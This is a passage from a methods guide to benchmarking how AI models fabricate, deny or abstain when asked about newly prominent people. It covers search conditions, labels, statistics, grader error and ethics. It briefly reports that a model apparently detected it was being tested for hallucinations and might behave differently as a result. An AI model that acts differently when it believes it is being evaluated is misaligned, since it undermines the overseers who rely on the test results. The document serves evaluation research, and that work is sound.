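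Li and Shi applied the same method to their author lists. The DeepSeek authors' score rose by 0.11, from 0.01 to 0.12, while that of the established control groups rose by 0.35, a difference of −0.24. They conclude that presence in the training data is far from enough for recognition. This is plausible for names in a long list, but the difference is hard to interpret because the DeepSeek authors started near zero, so their small absolute gain was also a twelvefold increase. Comparison groups should therefore start with similar scores.

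Developers also withdraw old models, so a tester should run the questions when each model comes out and save the replies. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only one of its two sets of questions because the model was unavailable when the other set was run.

### Questions

Each subject needs a neutral question and a presupposing one that asks about the same fact.

| Subject | Neutral | Presupposing |
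|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is there a politician called Julia Meyer? | Who is the politician Julia Meyer? |
| Office | Does Julia Meyer hold a government post? | When did Julia Meyer become justice minister? |
| Stated view | Has Julia Meyer taken a position on bail? | What is Julia Meyer's position on bail? |
| Exact quotation | Has Julia Meyer said anything publicly about bail? | What were Julia Meyer's exact words about bail? |

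For half of the people, the questions about views and quotations should cover a topic on which the person has no known public remarks. Otherwise, the test can't distinguish a model that has learned what someone said from one that always produces a plausible answer.

A test of outdated denial needs false statements as well as true ones. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) asked models to verify true news items and falsified versions of them, and counted a success only when a model judged both versions of an item correctly. A model that rejects everything would get half of the items right but none of the pairs. For newly prominent people, the scoring also needs a separate category for "I can't verify that", which is a reasonable reply to both versions when search is off.

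The main test shouldn't include instructions about uncertainty, because ordinary users rarely give any. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) used several such instructions, from telling models to answer only when confident to telling them to prefer no answer over a wrong one, and the share of unanswered questions changed with the wording. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Davidson and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to detect that they were probably testing it for hallucinations. Wording the questions naturally and mixing in unrelated ones should make this less likely.

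### Four search conditions

The tester should ask every question under four conditions, on the same day if possible, since both the news and the products change quickly.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No search | Stored knowledge and willingness to abstain |
| Optional search | Whether the assistant searches, and the result that users see |
| Required search | Queries, choice of sources and use of what they contain |
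| Fixed documents | Use of the documents alone |

When search is optional, the tester should use the product's normal settings and record the product, model, date, queries and pages opened. For the fixed documents, Lai and Huang offer a good example. They wrote three passages of similar length and style for each question. One supported the right answer, another supported a false answer, and the third didn't contain an answer.

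Their results show why the test should include false passages. When the prompt let models use both the passage and their own knowledge, the six models adopted the false answer 72 to 94 per cent of the time for events after their cutoffs. Telling them to check the passage's reliability, then answer from it or abstain, didn't reliably prevent this. With that instruction, GPT-5.1 still adopted the false answer 91 per cent of the time, down from 92, and its accuracy with true passages fell from 87 to 78 per cent. Because instructions can affect accuracy, every model needs to receive the same ones with the documents.

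Passages that lack the answer should still come close to giving it. *RefusalBench* (2025) made some of these by replacing a price with a phrase such as "an undisclosed sum". An article about Meyer could mention that she discussed bail with reporters but leave out what she told them.

### Labelling the replies

Lai and Huang give each reply one of four labels: adopts the planted falsehood, answers correctly, abstains or makes another error. For newly prominent people, the last label would cover several very different failures. The labels below separate them, and a reply can have more than one.

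| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Correct | The evidence supports the answer |
| Stale | The answer was true before the rise but isn't now, and the reply gives no date |
| Fabrication | A specific claim is false, and no page the assistant read contains it |
| Sourced falsehood | A claim is false, but a page the assistant read contains it |
| Outdated denial | The reply rejects a true recent fact or says that the person doesn't exist |
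| Namesake confusion | The claim is true of someone with the same or a similar name |
| Unverifiable | The evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim |
| Abstention | The reply says the model doesn't know, or declines to answer |

A list of phrases isn't enough to identify abstentions. The list Zhao and colleagues used in 2024 includes "There doesn't seem to be", so "There doesn't seem to be a minister of that name" would count as an abstention even though it is an outdated denial.

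Graders should label abstentions before they count claims. *It's All Training* (2026) found that software for splitting answers into claims also splits abstentions, mostly into claims about the model's own knowledge. "I have no information about Julia Meyer" may be true, but counting it as a correct fact about her would make the model look more accurate than it is.

### Checking quotations against a dated archive

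For each person, the tester needs an archive of interviews, speeches, transcripts and news reports, with the date of each item and the date when the tester saved it. The tester should stop changing the archive on the day of the test, except to immediately save any pages the assistant opens.

A program can search this archive for the exact words, ignoring differences in punctuation, and then for close matches. A person should read each match to check who was speaking and whether the quotation was a translation or a paraphrase. If the reply names a source and the words aren't in it, the attribution is false. If the reply names no source and the archive has no match, the quotation is unverifiable.

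Even an established reference source is incomplete. In a study by Bang and colleagues, people checking models' claims against Wikipedia found no evidence for or against 5 per cent of them. That share will probably be higher for claims about someone who has been in the news for only a week. The tester could estimate how much the archive misses by collecting 50 remarks from recordings that weren't used to build it, then checking how many the archive contains. If it contains 20, its coverage is about 40 per cent.

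The published results should therefore give the rate of invented quotations as a range. If 10 per cent of quotations are definitely invented and 15 per cent are unverifiable, the true rate lies between 10 and 25 per cent.

### Measures

The basic measures are the shares of replies that contain a fabrication, an outdated denial or an abstention, for each group of people and each condition. These shares should be calculated over all replies, with a separate rate for attempted answers. Needless abstention is the share of questions about long-famous people that the model declines to answer, counting only questions it can answer correctly on another attempt. A single score with a penalty for wrong answers could combine these measures, but separate rates show which failure needs attention.

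When search is optional, the total error rate has two parts:

P(error) = P(search) × P(error | search) + P(no search) × P(error | no search)

P(error | search) is the chance of an error when the assistant searches. Evidence from other subjects suggests that it can be high. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test on law, research, medicine and programming in which Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 per cent of cases without web search and about 30 per cent with it. If those rates held and the model searched half the time, it would hallucinate in 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 45 per cent of cases. Better decisions about when to search could lower this to 30 per cent, but further improvement would require better searching or better use of the results.

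### A worked example

Suppose a tester chooses 200 people who became famous in the six months after a model's effective cutoff and asks all eight questions about each, with search optional. The figures in this example are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, each reply has only one label and every claim is verifiable.

| Result | Searched | Didn't search | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 952 | 144 | 1,096 |
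| Fabrication | 64 | 160 | 224 |
| Outdated denial | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| Namesake confusion | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Stale or sourced falsehood | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Abstention | 56 | 96 | 152 |
| Total | 1,120 | 480 | 1,600 |

The assistant searched on 70 per cent of the questions and made errors in 112 of those 1,120 replies, or 10 per cent. Without searching, it made errors in 240 of 480, or 50 per cent. The overall error rate was 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 22 per cent. Most of the errors came when it didn't search.

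Searching every time might not cut the error rate to 10 per cent, because the assistant may have skipped the questions for which search works badly. The required-search condition can test this. Suppose the error rate there is 18 per cent. If the 70 per cent of questions that the assistant would have searched for anyway still have a 10 per cent error rate, the others must have a rate of (0.18 − 0.7 × 0.1) ÷ 0.3, or about 37 per cent. Searching would then help with the skipped questions, but much less than the table suggests.

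#### How precise is the 22 per cent?

For 1,600 independent replies, the standard error is

√(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 1,600) = 1.04 percentage points

and the 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that, or ±2 points. But the replies aren't independent. If the assistant confuses Julia Meyer with the swimmer of the same name, it may get all eight questions about her wrong. At the other extreme, if all eight replies about each person were always right or wrong together, the test would contain only 200 separate observations and the margin would be ±5.7 points.

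*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for cases in between:

clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + S ÷ n²)

Here n is the number of replies. S is calculated by subtracting the average score from each reply's score, multiplying the two differences for every pair of replies about the same person, and adding up the products. Each pair counts twice, once in each order. When replies about a person tend to be wrong together, S is positive and the margin grows.

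If the correlation between replies about the same person is 0.4, the variance is 1 + 7 × 0.4 = 3.8 times as large as for independent replies. The standard error becomes 1.04 × √3.8 = 2.02 points, about twice what the ordinary calculation gives, and the result is 22 per cent ±4. Underestimates like this seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations were 40 to 60 per cent too small.

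Asking more questions about the same people reduces the margin of error very little. With ten times as many replies and the same correlation, it shrinks only from 4.0 to 3.7 points. Doubling the number of people to 400 reduces it to 2.8. The tester can also estimate the margin by repeatedly drawing 200 people at random from the sample, with replacement, and keeping all of each person's replies together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this method.

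#### Comparing two models

When two models answer questions about the same people, the tester should subtract one model's error rate from the other's for each person before calculating the standard error. As *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the paired standard error depends on how much these differences vary:

standard error of the difference = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of people)

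If the standard deviation is 0.3, the margin for 200 people is ±4.2 points. If each model were tested on a different set of 200 people, the margin would be about ±5.6 points. Even the paired test may miss a useful improvement, because the tester would need about 280 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 22 to 17 per cent.

When a test compares several models, groups and error types, some differences will look important by chance. *When the Text Is Silent* reduced this risk by exploring the data on 300 of its 995 people, finalizing its predictions, and then testing them on the other 695. One effect of famous names on GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of job applicants shrank from 0.36 points in the first 300 to 0.15 in the other 695 and was no longer statistically significant. A test of newly prominent people should reserve part of its sample in the same way.

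### Errors by the grader

Thousands of replies are too many for people to grade by hand, so another model would probably do most of the grading. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how this can go wrong. They had three small models answer the same 300 general-knowledge questions. A person labelled all 900 answers, and seven models then graded them with different instructions.

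Under one instruction, the graders had to mark anything that the short reference answer didn't support. Under another, they had to mark only contradictions and specific false claims. The table gives totals for two of the graders, calculated from the published counts. The human annotator judged 499 answers acceptable and 401 hallucinated.

| Grader and instruction | Acceptable answers marked as hallucinated | Hallucinated answers missed |
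|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, unsupported claims | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, false claims | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, unsupported claims | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, false claims | 54 | 58 |

With the "unsupported" instruction, GPT-5.4 marked three-quarters of the acceptable answers as hallucinated, often because they added true details that weren't in the reference. Lengthening the "false claims" instruction didn't consistently help, so the choice of standard mattered more than how fully the prompt explained it.

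A test of how models handle newly prominent people needs two standards for judging claims. When the model is given a fixed set of documents to answer from, a claim the documents don't support is an error even if it is true. In the other conditions, a claim that doesn't appear in the references should count as unverifiable, because references about these people are especially incomplete.

The tester can also correct a measured rate for the grader's known errors:

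true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the "false claims" instruction, GPT-5.4 had a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent and a detection rate of 88 per cent. If it found fabrication in 30 per cent of replies, the corrected rate would be (0.30 − 0.15) ÷ (0.88 − 0.15), or about 21 per cent. The correction works only if the grader's error rates are the same on the new replies. People should therefore check a sample from every group and every model family, particularly since the software behind *EHQ-3000* was harsher on some families than on others.

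The grader also has a training cutoff. If its data end before Meyer's appointment, it could mark a correct answer as false and accept an outdated denial. Li and Shi let their grader reject claims using its own knowledge, which is reasonable for established researchers but risky for newly prominent people. For them, the grader should rely on the dated archive even when the archive conflicts with its training data.

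Graders can also differ in strictness. When Li and Shi had three models grade the same 538 replies, Gemini found recognition in 57 per cent, Claude in 58 per cent and GPT-5.1 in 42 per cent, though all three ranked the groups in the same order. Results from different graders are therefore not directly comparable, even if each grader ranks the models correctly.

Monperrus reports better results for his own biography. The best graders identified known errors with an F1 score of 0.93, which combines the share of errors they found with the share of the passages they flagged that were actually wrong. However, he could supply the correct facts himself, and few people in the news will do that for a tester.

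### Keeping the test current

The sample becomes outdated as newer models learn about the people in it. Lai and Huang recommend keeping the old questions to measure change on the same material, adding a new set from recent events, and reporting the two separately. A single average would mix improvement in the models with changes in question difficulty.

People gradually stop being useful test subjects as more is written about them. Among events with similar numbers of page views, Li and Shi found that recognition was 13 percentage points lower for those from 2023 than for those from 2021, which they attribute partly to later writing about the older events. A person who became prominent shortly before one model's cutoff may therefore remain useful for several later models, and the tester can see how the errors change as coverage grows.

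The right answers change as well. If Meyer resigns, "She is the justice minister" is no longer true, so each answer needs a start date and, where necessary, an end date. If the questions are published, later models may train on them. Bang and colleagues limited this risk in *HalluLens* by generating new test questions for each run. For real people, the tester could keep some names private until the next set is ready.

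### Care for the people in the test

A test like this produces false statements about real people on purpose. The worked example produced 224 fabrications about 200 people. Some will be harmless, such as a wrong university, but others may concern crimes, illness or private life. Al-Sibai's *If You Ask AI Who You're Married To* describes how ChatGPT and Gemini invented spouses for real people.

Publishing the raw replies could spread false claims, because invented quotations could appear in search results and another assistant could repeat them without the warning that they are false. The tester should publish totals, replace names and identifying details in examples, and let only approved researchers read the full replies. False passages for the fixed-documents condition should stay offline and contain only mild errors, such as a wrong date.

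*When the Text Is Silent* relied on public records about famous people and stated that it involved no human subjects. That reasoning is weaker for the obscure controls, who haven't chosen public life. The tester should ask for their consent. Monperrus effectively gave his by testing models on himself. Volunteers could also help with the grading, but they may have more written about them online than other obscure people, which would make the control group less representative.

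Murder suspects are the hardest group to decide whether to include. They are among the people most likely to go from obscurity to worldwide attention in a day, so without them the test would miss an important part of the problem. But asking a model about them risks producing false accusations against someone a court may later acquit. A reasonable compromise would be to leave out minors, victims and people awaiting trial, and to study suspects only after their cases have ended, using replies the tester saved from earlier models. Suspects whose names weren't on the list in time will have no saved replies, so the test can't include them.
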